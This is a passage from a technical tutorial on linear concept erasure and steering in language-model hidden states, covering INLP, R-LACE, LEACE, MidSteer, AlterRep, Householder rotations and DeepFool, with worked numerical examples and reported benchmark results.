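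Classification has no such formula. The set of projections that delete k directions isn't convex (the average of two projections is generally not a projection), which makes the game hard to solve. R-LACE (Relaxed Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure) enlarges the set to include all such averages. The enlarged set, called the Fantope, consists of symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and have a fixed sum. The algorithm alternates between a gradient step that improves the predictor and one that changes P to increase the predictor's loss. After each step on P, it replaces P with the nearest matrix in the Fantope.

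On GloVe, R-LACE reduced a linear gender classifier to almost 50% accuracy by deleting one direction, a level INLP hadn't reached after deleting 20. The 2020 paper had concluded from INLP that dozens to hundreds of directions encode gender in word vectors. The R-LACE result suggests that this number mostly reflected which directions INLP deleted.

The same contrast appears in BERT's representations of short biographies. Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender from these representations and then refitted a linear classifier for profession. Always guessing the more common gender would be correct 53.52% of the time.

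| Method | Directions deleted | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.32% | 79.14% |
| INLP | 1 | 98.98% | 79.09% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.21% | 71.94% |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.48% | 78.86% |
| R-LACE | 100 | 52.77% | 77.28% |

Removing one direction with R-LACE was about as effective as removing a hundred with INLP, and it lowered profession accuracy by 0.3 points rather than 7.2. R-LACE also did less harm when both methods removed 100 directions.

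### Comparisons with later erasers

If the difference between class averages is the direction that matters, one can compute it directly, without training. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposes this method as Mean Projection. For a concept with two values, the direction is the same as Xᵀy. On word vectors, one projection removed gender information about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed fewer of the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words. INLP scored better on a test of gender stereotypes. In the 2025 comparison on BERT, Mean Projection and LEACE, which also derives its projection from statistics of the data, each needed 41 projections for the dependency labels.

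*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that small deletions can suffice in larger models too. It studied how 11 language models with up to 14 billion parameters encode whether an answer is correct. Within a subspace of two to eight dimensions, comparing a state's distances to the average states for correct and incorrect answers worked about as well as a trained linear probe. The two classes therefore differ mainly in their means, and erasure with R-LACE reduced detection to chance.

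The ranking changes when erasure is measured with a nonlinear probe. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) erased three concepts (sycophancy, gender and safety) from 13 language models, giving 39 cases. It then trained a small neural network on the edited states and measured how far its accuracy was from the majority baseline. Among edits that lowered accuracy on a control concept by no more than five percentage points, the average gap was 16.0 points for INLP, 19.0 for LEACE and 11.5 for IGBP, which repeatedly steps towards the boundary of a neural probe. INLP may do better than LEACE here because removing its surplus directions also removes some nonlinear information.

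Avitan and colleagues' own method moves states along the gradient of a neural probe, but only in directions that nearby unedited states vary in. It reduced the gap to 1.1 points when applied after INLP and to 0.7 when applied after LEACE or IGBP. The method takes about eight minutes for one concept on a current GPU, whereas LEACE takes a few seconds.

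## How LEACE reaches a boundary by a different route

LEACE, short for "least-squares concept erasure", needs the average state of each class and the covariance matrix of all the states. A program can accumulate both while sentences run through the network. The method takes only a few seconds because it doesn't train a probe or search for a subspace. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) derived it in *LEACE* from a theorem that gives the exact conditions under which linear probes fail.

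### When linear probes fail

Label each singular state z = 0 and each plural state z = 1. Let μ now stand for the average of all the states (h̄ above), p for the share of them that are plural, and δ for the average plural state minus the average singular state. Belrose and colleagues prove that these conditions are equivalent:

- No linear probe achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, whichever convex loss it minimises. This is linear guardedness.
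- Both classes have the same average state, so δ = 0.
- Every coordinate of the state has zero covariance with the label.

Equal averages are algebraically equivalent to zero covariance. The research group EleutherAI shows in a blog post that the covariance between h and z is p(1 − p)δ, which is zero only if δ is zero.

If both classes have the same average hidden state μ, a linear probe trained with a convex loss can do no better than a constant prediction. The usual losses for logistic regression and support vector machines are both convex. With a convex loss, the loss at an average prediction never exceeds the average of the losses, so replacing every prediction in a class with the class's average prediction cannot raise the expected loss. Because the probe is linear, its average prediction for a class is also its prediction for the class's average state. Both classes average μ, so every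 replaced prediction is the same constant, w·μ + b.

For the converse, suppose the best logistic probe is a constant, so it assigns every state the probability p. At a minimum, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to each weight is zero. These derivatives are the averages of (p − z)h, which equal the negative of the covariance between h and z. The covariance is therefore zero, so the two classes have the same average state. Ravfogel and colleagues had already found that deleting the covariance direction prevents linear regression from predicting the concept. The theorem extends this result to every convex loss and to concepts with more than two values.

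Accuracy is not a convex loss, so the theorem does not cover it. Suppose a state is a single number. Singular states are −1 nine times in ten and 9 otherwise, and plural states are 1 nine times in ten and −9 otherwise. Both classes average 0, so logistic regression gains nothing from a non-zero weight, but a threshold at 0 classifies 90% of the states correctly. Belrose and colleagues describe LEACE as preventing all linear classifiers from detecting a concept, which is true of classifiers trained in the usual way but not of every threshold someone might choose.

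### Whiten, project, unwhiten

An affine edit has the form r(h) = Ph + c, where P is a matrix and c is a constant vector. It changes the difference between the class averages from δ to Pδ, so it guards the concept exactly when Pδ = 0. Nullspace projection along a probe's weight vector w meets this condition only if w is parallel to δ. In the dataset from the previous section, w is (3, 4) and δ is (6, 2), which are not parallel, so one round of INLP was not enough.

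The condition determines what P must delete but not where the states should land. Ravfogel and colleagues used perpendicular projections because these move a state to the nearest point of a given subspace. But the condition does not fix the subspace, so Belrose and colleagues choose the one that makes the average edit as small as possible. The result is usually an oblique projection, which moves states onto a plane at a slant.

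With Σ for the covariance matrix of all the states, which we assume is invertible, the procedure is:

1. Whiten the states. Subtract μ and multiply by Σ^(−1/2), so that all coordinates are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1.
2. Project. Delete the component along the whitened mean difference, Σ^(−1/2)δ, by ordinary perpendicular projection.
3. Unwhiten. Multiply by Σ^(1/2) and add μ back.

In the earlier dataset, μ is (3, −1) and the coordinates are uncorrelated with standard deviations of 4 and 2, so whitening subtracts μ and then divides the coordinates by 4 and 2. The state (3, 4) becomes (0, 2.5), and the mean difference becomes (1.5, 1). Removing the state's component along (1.5, 1) leaves about (−1.15, 1.73). Multiplying the coordinates by 4 and 2 and adding μ back gives about (−1.62, 2.46).

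The three steps reduce to one formula. The projection deletes

Σ^(−1/2)δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

from the whitened state, and multiplying by Σ^(1/2) turns Σ^(−1/2)δ back into δ. So

r(h) = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

The quantity in square brackets is a single number, so every state moves along δ. For a concept with k values, LEACE deletes at most k − 1 directions. Belrose and colleagues removed information about 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT's states by deleting 17 directions. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 directions and still left some of that information.

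If Σ isn't invertible, the pseudoinverse takes the place of the inverse. Any coordinate that never varies keeps its value.

### The plane where the states land

Multiplying r(h) − μ by δᵀΣ⁻¹ gives zero for every h, so LEACE puts every state on the hyperplane through μ with normal Σ⁻¹δ. In the earlier dataset, Σ⁻¹δ is (3/8, 1/2), which points along (3, 4), and μ has a logit of zero. The hyperplane is therefore the decision boundary of the running example.

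Boundary projection moves (3, 4) by 4 units to (0.6, 0.8), and LEACE moves it by about 4.87 units to another point on the same line. The advantage of the longer move is that LEACE sends both class averages to μ, whereas boundary projection leaves them 3.6 units apart along the line.

LEACE is also a nearest-point projection under the Mahalanobis norm, which measures a move relative to how much the states vary in that direction. Setting M = Σ⁻¹ in the general-norm formula gives this norm. The normal is w = Σ⁻¹δ, so the direction of movement is M⁻¹w = ΣΣ⁻¹δ = δ, and each state moves along δ to the point on the plane that is nearest in this norm.

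Whether this plane is a fitted probe's boundary depends on the fitting method and the class balance. A least-squares probe always has a weight vector parallel to Σ⁻¹δ. But its prediction at μ is the average label p, and its boundary is where the prediction equals 0.5, so the boundary passes through μ only when the classes are balanced. The same holds for logistic regression if both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, the probe has plenty of data and there is no penalty on its weights. A strong penalty turns the weight vector towards δ. A support vector machine may find another direction, because only the states near its margin or on the wrong side of it determine the fit.

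### A Gaussian example

Suppose singular and plural states are equally common and Gaussian, with averages (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The best linear probe uses the score h₁ − 0.8h₂, so w = (1, −0.8) and b = 0. The second coordinate has the same average in both classes, but subtracting it cancels some noise in the first. The score averages −1 for singular states and 1 for plural ones, with a standard deviation of 0.6 within each class, which gives an accuracy of about 95%.

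The mean squared score is 0.36 + 1 = 1.36, and ‖w‖² is 1.64, so boundary projection moves states by a mean squared distance of 0.83. A new probe can still use the score 0.8h₁ + h₂, which the projection leaves unchanged. This score averages −0.8 in one class and 0.8 in the other, with a standard deviation of about 1.71, so the new probe is about 68% accurate.

For LEACE, δ is (2, 0). The variance of the first coordinate across both classes is 2, because the difference between the class averages adds 1. The formula gives r(h) = (0.8h₂, h₂), at a mean squared distance of 1.36. Mean Projection deletes the mean-difference direction, which gives (0, h₂) at a mean squared distance of 2. Both results depend only on h₂, which has the same distribution in both classes, so a new probe's accuracy falls to 50%.

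| Edit | Mean squared distance, Euclidean | Mean squared distance, Mahalanobis | Accuracy of a new linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| Boundary projection | 0.83 | 1.32 | 68% |
| LEACE | 1.36 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Deleting the mean difference | 2.00 | 1.47 | 50% |

LEACE changes the hidden state less on average than deleting the mean difference does, because it replaces h₁ with the best linear prediction from h₂ instead of with zero. Belrose and colleagues give a simpler example with two coordinates. The first is −1 or 1 at random, independently of the label, and the second is the sum of the first and the label (here also coded as −1 or 1). Only the second is correlated with the label. Setting it to zero gives a mean squared change of 2, while replacing it with a copy of the first gives 1.

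If 70% of the states in the Gaussian example are plural, μ moves to (0.4, 0), and LEACE puts every state on the line h₁ − 0.8h₂ = 0.4. The best probe for the unedited states has its boundary at about h₁ − 0.8h₂ = −0.15, and it assigns every edited state a 96% probability of being plural. A probe trained after the edit would assign 70%. LEACE has erased the concept, but someone who checks only the old probe might conclude that it has made every subject plural.

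### In what sense each edit is smallest

Boundary projection moves each state the smallest distance that puts it on one probe's boundary. In the Gaussian example, it moves states less than LEACE does because it doesn't have to make the class means equal. The smallest orthogonal projection that does make them equal removes the component along the mean difference and leaves μ fixed.

LEACE has the smallest mean squared distance of all affine edits that equalise the averages. More surprisingly, it is smallest in every norm that comes from an inner product, whereas boundary projection changes with the norm. To see why, write the edit as subtracting E(h − μ) from h. (An extra constant shift would only lengthen the average move.) The condition Pδ = 0 becomes Eδ = δ. If eᵢ is row i of E, then coordinate i of the move has a mean square of eᵢᵀΣeᵢ, which we minimise subject to eᵢ·δ = δᵢ. The method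 of Lagrange multipliers gives

eᵢ = δᵢ · Σ⁻¹δ / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ),

and stacking these rows produces the LEACE formula. Each coordinate's mean square is as small as it can be, so any weighted sum of them is too. The argument works in any set of perpendicular axes, and every inner-product norm is a weighted sum of squares in some such set.

Moving along δ also helps when the probe may not match the direction that matters. EleutherAI proves that if a linear predictor beats a constant guess on a standard convex loss, its weight vector has a positive dot product with δ. A step along −δ therefore lowers the "plural" score of every such predictor, and no other direction guarantees this. In the Gaussian example, a probe with weight vector (1, 2) and no bias is about 64% accurate, but its dot product with (1, −0.8), the weight vector used for boundary projection, is −0.6. Boundary projection from a state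 on the plural side therefore raises this probe's "plural" score.

An oblique projection can lengthen a state, as when LEACE moves (0, 1) in this example to (0.8, 1). Belrose and colleagues found in early experiments that applying LEACE at every layer made the states in some models grow until the output was no longer a valid number. They fixed this by mixing LEACE's matrix with a perpendicular projection's. Both matrices satisfy Pδ = 0, so any mixture of them does too. The cause of the growth is unclear. LEACE changes the covariance of the states used to fit it from Σ to Σ − δδᵀ/(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), which cannot raise their total variance, so rounding errors or states unlike the fitted ones are more likely explanations.

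Smaller edits exist outside the affine family. EleutherAI derives the smallest edit that can be any function of h. It still moves states along δ, but the amount depends on the true probability that a state is plural given h, instead of on a linear function of h. This reduces the size of the edit in the Gaussian example from 1.36 to about 1.17. Using it on real hidden states would require estimating that probability in hundreds of dimensions, which is hard.

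If the experimenter knows each state's label, this figure falls to 1. With balanced classes, EleutherAI's label-aware version of LEACE adds δ/2 to every singular state and subtracts δ/2 from every plural one. This equalises the averages but can make the label easier for a nonlinear probe to read. Suppose a state is a single number, which is 1 for 60% of plural subjects and 40% of singular ones, and 0 for the rest. Before the edit, no probe can be more than 60% accurate. After it, singular states are 0.1 or 1.1 and plural ones are −0.1 or 0.9, so the number reveals the label. EleutherAI reports that networks trained on data edited in this way often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. Ordinary LEACE cannot add information about the label, because it uses only the state.

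### Switching a concept

Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, extend the covariance condition from erasing a concept to switching it. For a concept with two values that together cover the whole dataset, they require the edited states to have the opposite covariance with the label,

Cov(r(h), z) = −Cov(h, z).

The smallest affine edit that achieves this is LEACE-Switch, which is LEACE with its step doubled. A strength of 1 erases the concept and a strength of 2 switches it, so the strength corresponds to the step factor t. In the earlier dataset, the doubled step moves (3, 4) to about (−6.23, 0.92). The probe logit there is −20, the same as at the perpendicular mirror image (−1.8, −2.4), though the two points are far apart.

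The edit swaps the class averages only if the classes are balanced. If 70% of the states are plural, the edit moves the plural average from μ + 0.3δ to μ − 0.3δ, which is only 60% of the way to the original singular average, μ − 0.7δ. It moves the singular average to μ + 0.7δ, overshooting the original plural average by 40% of the distance between the original averages.

Gaintseva and colleagues also show that a common steering method, which removes a state's component along the mean difference, is identical to LEACE when states have zero mean, uncorrelated coordinates and unit variances. Subtracting that component twice gives LEACE-Switch under the same assumptions, which real hidden states rarely satisfy.

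LEACE-Switch has a further drawback when someone wants to switch in one direction only. A user who wants an image generator to draw motorcycles instead of horses presumably doesn't want it to turn motorcycles into horses, and most images contain neither. MidSteer, the more general method, uses one label z₁ for the source concept (horses) and another, z₂, for the target (motorcycles), and requires

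Cov(r(h), z₁) = Cov(h, z₂).

With a = Cov(h, z₁) and c = Cov(h, z₂), the smallest affine edit is

r(h) = h + (c − a) · [aᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / (aᵀΣ⁻¹a).

If z₂ is constant, c is zero and the formula reduces to LEACE. If z₂ = 1 − z₁, then c = −a and the result is LEACE-Switch. In general, a state's score for the source concept determines how far it moves, so a motorcycle state barely moves if its horse score is near zero.

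Gaintseva and colleagues tested this on SDXL, an image generator. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description, to measure how strongly each image resembled a motorcycle. For prompts about horses, the score rose from 49.1 to 68.8 with LEACE-Switch and to 68.7 with MidSteer. For prompts about motorcycles, it fell from 70.7 to 53.3 with LEACE-Switch but stayed at 70.7 with MidSteer. The comparison somewhat favours MidSteer, because LEACE-Switch assumes that horses and motorcycles make up the whole dataset, which they don't.

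In another test, which tried to switch toxicity to helpfulness in the language model Llama-2-7B-chat, MidSteer at a strength of 5 reduced an automatic toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281 and left a helpfulness score unchanged. LEACE-Switch reduced toxicity only to 0.346 at the same strength. But MidSteer meets its covariance condition at a strength of 1, so the proof that it is the smallest edit doesn't apply to this result.

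### What linear erasure leaves behind

Even a linear predictor can show some bias after LEACE, because guardedness concerns averages over the whole dataset. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and measured the gap between men and women in how often a classifier recognised members of a given profession. The gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, then rose to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the edited states. LEACE ensures that a linear classifier's average score for "nurse" is the same for men and women overall, but the averages for male and female nurses can still differ.

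Nonlinear predictors can use any difference between the classes other than their averages. In the Gaussian example there is no such difference, because LEACE gives both classes the same distribution, so no probe can tell them apart. But suppose the edited states are Gaussian along a line with the same average, and the plural ones are spread three times as widely as the others. A probe that predicts "plural" for states far from the centre is then right about 74% of the time. The small neural networks that Avitan and colleagues trained after LEACE also recovered much of the erased information.

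BERT's later layers are nonlinear too, so they may be able to read a concept that LEACE has hidden from linear probes. Belrose and colleagues note that even the output probabilities of a multiclass logistic probe can leak an erased concept to a second classifier stacked on top. They still consider linear erasure useful for deep networks, since other research suggests that networks often store features in linear subspaces. The theorem cannot establish that a particular network stores a particular concept this way, so this remains an empirical assumption.

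Erasing nonlinear information is much harder. Kernel methods, which compare states nonlinearly, make the information undetectable to one kernel, but another can often still detect it. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can prevent every nonlinear predictor from recovering a concept without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the states could encode the concept cryptographically. A more modest improvement on LEACE might be possible, and d_model's *Discovering Concept Editing Algorithms with LLM Agents* claims that AI agents have found methods that work better than LEACE against nonlinear probes with equally small edits.

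## How AlterRep moves a state past the boundary

LEACE-Switch turns an erasing edit into a switching one by doubling its step. AlterRep, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in their 2021 study of relative clauses, had already done something similar with nullspace projection. INLP sets a state's components along certain directions to zero. AlterRep uses the same directions but gives each component the sign of the class the experimenter wants and rescales it.

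In that study's example, "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the blank is outside the relative clause, so the verb should agree with "skater". A positive counterfactual encodes the blank as inside the clause, where the subject is "officers", so it should make "are" more likely. A negative counterfactual encodes the blank as outside the clause. The experimenter can construct both from a state on either side of the boundary.

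If a direction also encoded grammatical number, flipping it would change the verb for the wrong reason. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore put every verb in the training sentences in the past tense, which doesn't mark number except in "was" and "were". They also used the same words as examples of both classes. For example, "book" is inside a relative clause in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" and outside one in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies", so the classifiers couldn't succeed by recognising the word.

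### The equations and the proof

INLP supplies m perpendicular weight vectors w₁, …, wₘ (eight in this study), which we scale to length 1. With h_N for the nullspace part of a state,

h = h_N + Σᵢ (wᵢ·h) wᵢ.

AlterRep leaves h_N alone and replaces the rest. With α for a positive number that sets the strength of the edit, the positive and negative counterfactuals are

h⁺ = h_N + α Σᵢ |wᵢ·h| wᵢ

h⁻ = h_N − α Σᵢ |wᵢ·h| wᵢ.

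(The paper equivalently writes the signs as powers of −1.) If α were zero, both formulas would reduce to nullspace projection.

The proof that every INLP classifier then predicts the desired class takes one line. Take the dot product of h⁻ with any of the weight vectors, wⱼ. The nullspace part contributes nothing, and neither do the other weight vectors, because they are perpendicular to wⱼ. What remains is

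wⱼ·h⁻ = −α |wⱼ·h|,

which is negative. The same steps give wⱼ·h⁺ = α |wⱼ·h|, which is positive. The only exception is a state with wⱼ·h = 0, which has no component to flip and stays on the plane.

The proof requires exactly perpendicular weight vectors. If w₁·w₂ were −0.1, a state more than ten times as far from the first plane as from the second would end up on the wrong side of the second. Using an orthonormal basis for the row space avoids this interference, but the basis vectors are not exactly the classifiers that INLP trained.

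The guarantee also covers only the classifiers that define the edit, so an edit can move a state to the desired side of a poor classifier's boundary without changing much else about how the state encodes the concept. In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) checked AlterRep with a separate probe trained on other data. On a test of subject-verb agreement across a prepositional phrase, this probe gave the desired grammatical number an average probability of 0.95 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct but only 0.50 in Pythia-70M, a much smaller model. For some tasks on Pythia, the accuracy of the probe that defined the edit had fallen to about 70%, and AlterRep became unstable until the researchers trained that probe on more data.

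### Converting between step sizes

The letter α means different things in different papers. When a state has to cross a plane, AlterRep multiplies its component along w by −α. A step factor of t multiplies that component by 1 − t, so α = t − 1. Hao and Linzen subtract α times the component, so their α equals t.

| Where a crossing state ends | Step factor t | α in AlterRep | α in Hao and Linzen |
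|---|---|---|---|
| On the plane | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| At its mirror image | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Four times its original distance past the plane | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Ravfogel and colleagues used α = 4 for their main results. Hao and Linzen tried 2, 3 and 5, with two, four or eight directions, and got the largest effect from α = 5 with eight directions. For a state that has to cross all eight planes, Ravfogel and colleagues' α = 4 and Hao and Linzen's α = 5 are the same edit, although the second looks stronger.

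The two methods differ for other states. Hao and Linzen's edit has no target class and reverses every component, while AlterRep reverses only the components with the wrong sign for the target class. Suppose INLP has found the directions (3, 4) and (4, −3), with positive scores meaning "plural". The state (1, 2) scores 11 on the first and −2 on the second, so the two classifiers disagree. To make it singular, AlterRep with α = 1 reverses only the first component and produces (−1.64, −1.52), with scores of −11 and −2. Hao and Linzen's edit with α = 2 produces (−1, −2), with scores of −11 and 2, so the classifiers still disagree.

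If a component already has the desired sign, AlterRep multiplies it by α, which corresponds to t = 1 − α. At α = 4, this pushes the state further from the plane, as Ravfogel and colleagues intend. At α = 1, the state doesn't change, and below 1 it moves towards the plane and so encodes the desired class more weakly.

### The missing bias

AlterRep's equations contain no bias term, so each of its planes passes through the origin. In the running example, with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, the mirror image of the state (3, 4) across the probe's decision boundary is (−1.8, −2.4), with a logit of −20. AlterRep with α = 1 instead reflects the state across the parallel plane through the origin, which gives (−3, −4), with a logit of −30. This point is two units beyond the mirror image.

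In the other direction, AlterRep can fail to cross the boundary. The probe classifies the state (0, −1) as singular, with a logit of −9. The positive counterfactual at α = 1 is (0.96, 0.28), which changes w·h from −4 to 4 but only raises the logit to −1, so the probe still classifies it as singular. A larger α helps, because the new logit is α|w·h| − 5. At α = 4, the edit fails only for states whose w·h lies between −1.25 and 1.25, even though the probe originally assigned these states a high probability of being singular, with logits between −6.25 and −3.75.

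This doesn't contradict the proof, which defines each classifier's prediction as the sign of w·h. But the classifiers in the study were support vector machines from scikit-learn, a Python library that fits a bias by default. If the fitted biases were far from zero, the proof covers slightly different classifiers from the ones that training produced. The repair is simple. For weight vectors of length 1 with biases bᵢ, the negative counterfactual becomes

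h⁻ = h_N − Σᵢ (bᵢ + α |wᵢ·h + bᵢ|) wᵢ,

and its logit for classifier j is −α |wⱼ·h + bⱼ|. For the positive counterfactual, the sign in front of α changes. With α = 1, this formula sends (3, 4) to (−1.8, −2.4).

### States near the plane stay near it

Even with the bias added, each edited state's distance past the plane is proportional to its original distance. At α = 4, a state that starts 5 units from the plane ends 20 units past it, and one that starts 0.1 units away ends 0.4 units past it. Both now have the right sign, which is all the proof establishes. But the second state has hardly moved, and the later layers may well respond to it much as they did before. An average over many sentences therefore mixes extreme edits with negligible ones.

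Aiming every state at the same logit, as RAPTOR does, avoids this. But proportional steps with α = 1 preserve the original spread of distances from the plane. If the two classes are symmetric about the plane, the edit therefore doesn't produce scores outside the range that later layers normally receive.

A flipped state can have a typical logit for its new class and still differ from the typical states in that class. In the earlier dataset, the singular states average (0, −2) and the plural ones (6, 0). The mirror image of (0, −2) across the decision boundary is (3.12, 2.16), which has the same logit as (6, 0), 13, but is 3.6 units away from it. The two points differ along (4, −3), the direction that still separated the classes after one round of INLP. Flipping along that direction too, across a boundary through the midpoint of the two averages, would move (3.12, 2.16) to (6, 0). Using several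 INLP directions makes the counterfactual more realistic in this case, but each extra direction also risks flipping something unrelated to the concept.

### How large α should be

Ravfogel and colleagues found similar trends for different values of α, but the largest values had side effects. At α = 8, and to a lesser degree at α = 6, the positive counterfactual also made verb errors more likely in control sentences, where the boundary of a relative clause shouldn't matter. They suggest that the edited states were too far from those BERT normally produces.

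These edits may be large relative to the state itself. If a state's squared length were spread evenly over its 768 dimensions, eight directions would hold about 1% of it, so the state's component in those directions would be about a tenth of its length. A state that has to cross all eight planes would then move by about half its length at α = 4 and about nine tenths at α = 8. The true figures could differ a good deal, because the directions INLP selects may hold more or less than an average share.

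Much smaller steps may be enough. When Canby and colleagues flipped subject number in BERT's last layer, α = 0.1 gave the best compromise between changing the concept and preserving other information. A separate probe then assigned the new number an average probability of 1.0000. If α has its original meaning here, the edited states were only a tenth as far from the planes as the original states, so such a high probability is rather surprising. Stronger edits eventually did more damage to the other property tested, the number of a nearby noun that was not the subject.

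### Reflections that keep a state's length

AlterRep lengthens any state with a component along its directions when α is above 1. With one direction and α = 4, it sends (3, 4) to (−12, −16), which is four times as long. Pham and Nguyen (2024), in *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*, argue that an edit should leave the length unchanged. They found that hidden states in the same layer of a language model have roughly the same length, whether the text is truthful or not. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard deviation of the lengths was between 2.5% and 7.3% of the mean in four models.

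Reflection across a plane through the origin preserves length, because it reverses the component along w and keeps everything else. In matrix form it multiplies the state by

H = I − 2wwᵀ/‖w‖²,

known as a Householder matrix. This is nullspace projection with the step doubled, and for a single direction it matches AlterRep with α = 1 whenever the state has to cross. Pham and Nguyen omit the probe's bias on purpose. The state (3, 4) has length 5, as does its reflection (−3, −4), but its mirror image across the biased boundary, (−1.8, −2.4), has length 3.

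Their method, Householder Pseudo-Rotation, edits only states that the probe classifies as undesirable, such as those from untruthful answers. It works as follows:

1. Reflect the state h across the probe's plane to get its mirror image h*, and compute the angle β between them.
2. Predict with a small neural network how far the state should turn. The network outputs an angle γ between 0 and 180 degrees.
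3. Rotate h through γ towards h*, within the plane that contains both.

The rotated state is

h′ = (sin γ / sin β) h* + (sin(β − γ) / sin β) h.

An angle of γ = 0 returns the original state, γ = β gives its mirror image, and γ = β/2 puts the state on the probe's plane. For example, (2, 1) has the mirror image (−0.4, −2.2), about 127 degrees away. Turning halfway gives about (1.79, −1.34). This is the nullspace projection (0.8, −0.6) stretched to the state's original length, so it is not the nearest point on the plane. The formula fails for a state parallel to w, such as (3, 4), because the mirror image is directly opposite and sin β is zero.

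Pham and Nguyen trained the angle network on pairs of correct and incorrect answers to the same question. The target for a state from an incorrect answer was its angle to the matching state from the correct answer, and the target for a state from a correct answer was zero. They then edited the five layers with the most accurate probes and tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. The version below has one correct option per question.

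| Model | Unedited | Reflection alone | Reflection and predicted angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 29.58% | 30.07% | 51.83% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 36.43% | 35.94% | 52.32% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 54.28% | 53.79% | 55.01% |

The standard errors are about 2.4 percentage points, so reflection alone had no detectable effect on any of the three models. Every reflected state was on the side that the probe associates with truthful answers, but the models still chose about the same proportion of false answers. Pham and Nguyen conclude that moving a state to the truthful side is not enough. The full method raised accuracy by 16 to 22 points on the two Llama models, but the gain on Mistral was also within the standard error.

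Reflection may have a weak effect because it turns the state by only a small angle. If a state's distance from the plane is 5% of its length, its mirror image is about 6 degrees away. This is another form of the earlier problem with proportional steps. The angle network can predict a much larger angle. It also takes the whole state as input, so it may use information about truthfulness that the linear probe doesn't capture.

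The full method barely affected ordinary text prediction. Llama-2's perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next word, rose from 13.71 to 13.72. Inference-time intervention, which adds a fixed vector to the outputs of selected attention heads, raised it to 14.20 at its recommended strength and to 133.74 at about three times that strength. Pham and Nguyen attribute the smaller increase to their method preserving the lengths of the vectors it edits. But their method also does not edit states that the probe classifies as desirable, and editing fewer states would also limit the increase.

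*Angular Steering* (2025) also rotates states, but within a fixed two-dimensional subspace instead of one that depends on the state, and it allows turns of more than 180 degrees.

### DeepFool's two per cent

DeepFool, an image attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, crosses the boundary by far less than any of these methods. For a linear classifier, it starts from the same perpendicular step as boundary projection, including the bias. For a nonlinear one, it approximates the classifier as linear at the current point, projects onto the approximate boundary, and repeats until the label changes.

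In the linear case, DeepFool's final factor of 1.02 is the step factor t, which corresponds to α = 0.02 in AlterRep's convention once the bias is restored. With this factor, the state (3, 4) ends 0.08 units past its boundary, compared with 16 units at α = 4. DeepFool's margin is tiny in absolute terms because its changes are small. For GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, the average change was 0.19% of the length of the image vector, so the last 2% of that change is about 0.004% of the vector's length.

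DeepFool also handles more than two classes, which AlterRep's two signs cannot. Suppose a probe for grammatical person has one score fₖ, with weight vector wₖ, for each of first, second and third person, and currently predicts class c. The distance to the boundary with another class k is

|fₖ − f_c| / ‖wₖ − w_c‖,

and the shortest way there is along wₖ − w_c. DeepFool picks whichever class is nearest. An experimenter who wants a particular class can use the same formula, but if that class isn't the nearest, the state may cross into a third class on the way and still be there when the scores of c and k are equal.

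## Why a state on the boundary often gives near-chance predictions

When a state crosses the probe's boundary, the probe's predicted class changes by definition. BERT's later layers determine whether the predicted verb changes too, and they choose between "is" and "are" by a separate rule. A simple model of that rule predicts the outcome for any step factor t.

### The downstream margin

Let m(h) be the later network's score for "are" minus its score for "is" when it receives the state h. This is the downstream margin. A positive margin means that "are" wins, and σ(m) is the probability of "are" as a share of the two verbs' combined probability. The simplest assumption is that the margin is linear, at least near the states of interest:

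m(h) = u·h + c.

The vector u determines how much each number in the state affects the margin. The constant c accounts for everything else that affects it, including evidence from other positions in the sentence. The formula has the same form as the probe's logit, but training the probe does not force u to equal w or c to equal b.

Write ŵ for w/‖w‖, the probe's direction scaled to length 1. A step factor of t moves the state to h − t·s·ŵ, so the margin becomes

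m(h(t)) = m(h) − t·s·(u·ŵ).

The answer changes where this is zero, which is at

t* = m(h) / (s·u·ŵ).

The denominator is how much a move to the boundary reduces the margin. If it has the same sign as m(h), the move weakens the original answer and t* is positive. If the signs differ, the move strengthens the original answer. If u is perpendicular to w, the move does not change the margin.

Boundary projection stops at t = 1, where the remaining margin is m(h)·(1 − 1/t*). It therefore reverses the answer only if 0 < t* < 1 and produces a tie only if t* = 1.

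*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that real margins behave this way. The researchers asked language models whether they would say certain statements, some of them typical of a psychopathic or narcissistic persona. They added multiples of a fixed vector to the hidden states and varied the number of example answers in the prompt. They then fitted a model in which the vector changes the log-odds of the persona's answer in proportion to its multiple, and the examples contribute a separate term. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the probabilities from Llama-3.1-8B. Because the two terms add up, a prompt with more examples needs less steering to reach even odds. The examples would change c in the margin formula.

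### Four networks and one edited state

The probe is again w = (3, 4) with b = −5. The state h = (3, 4) lies on the plural side, so the sentence might be "The authors that the teacher admires ___ happy". Its signed distance is 4, and boundary projection moves it to (0.6, 0.8). The verb prediction after projection depends on u and c.

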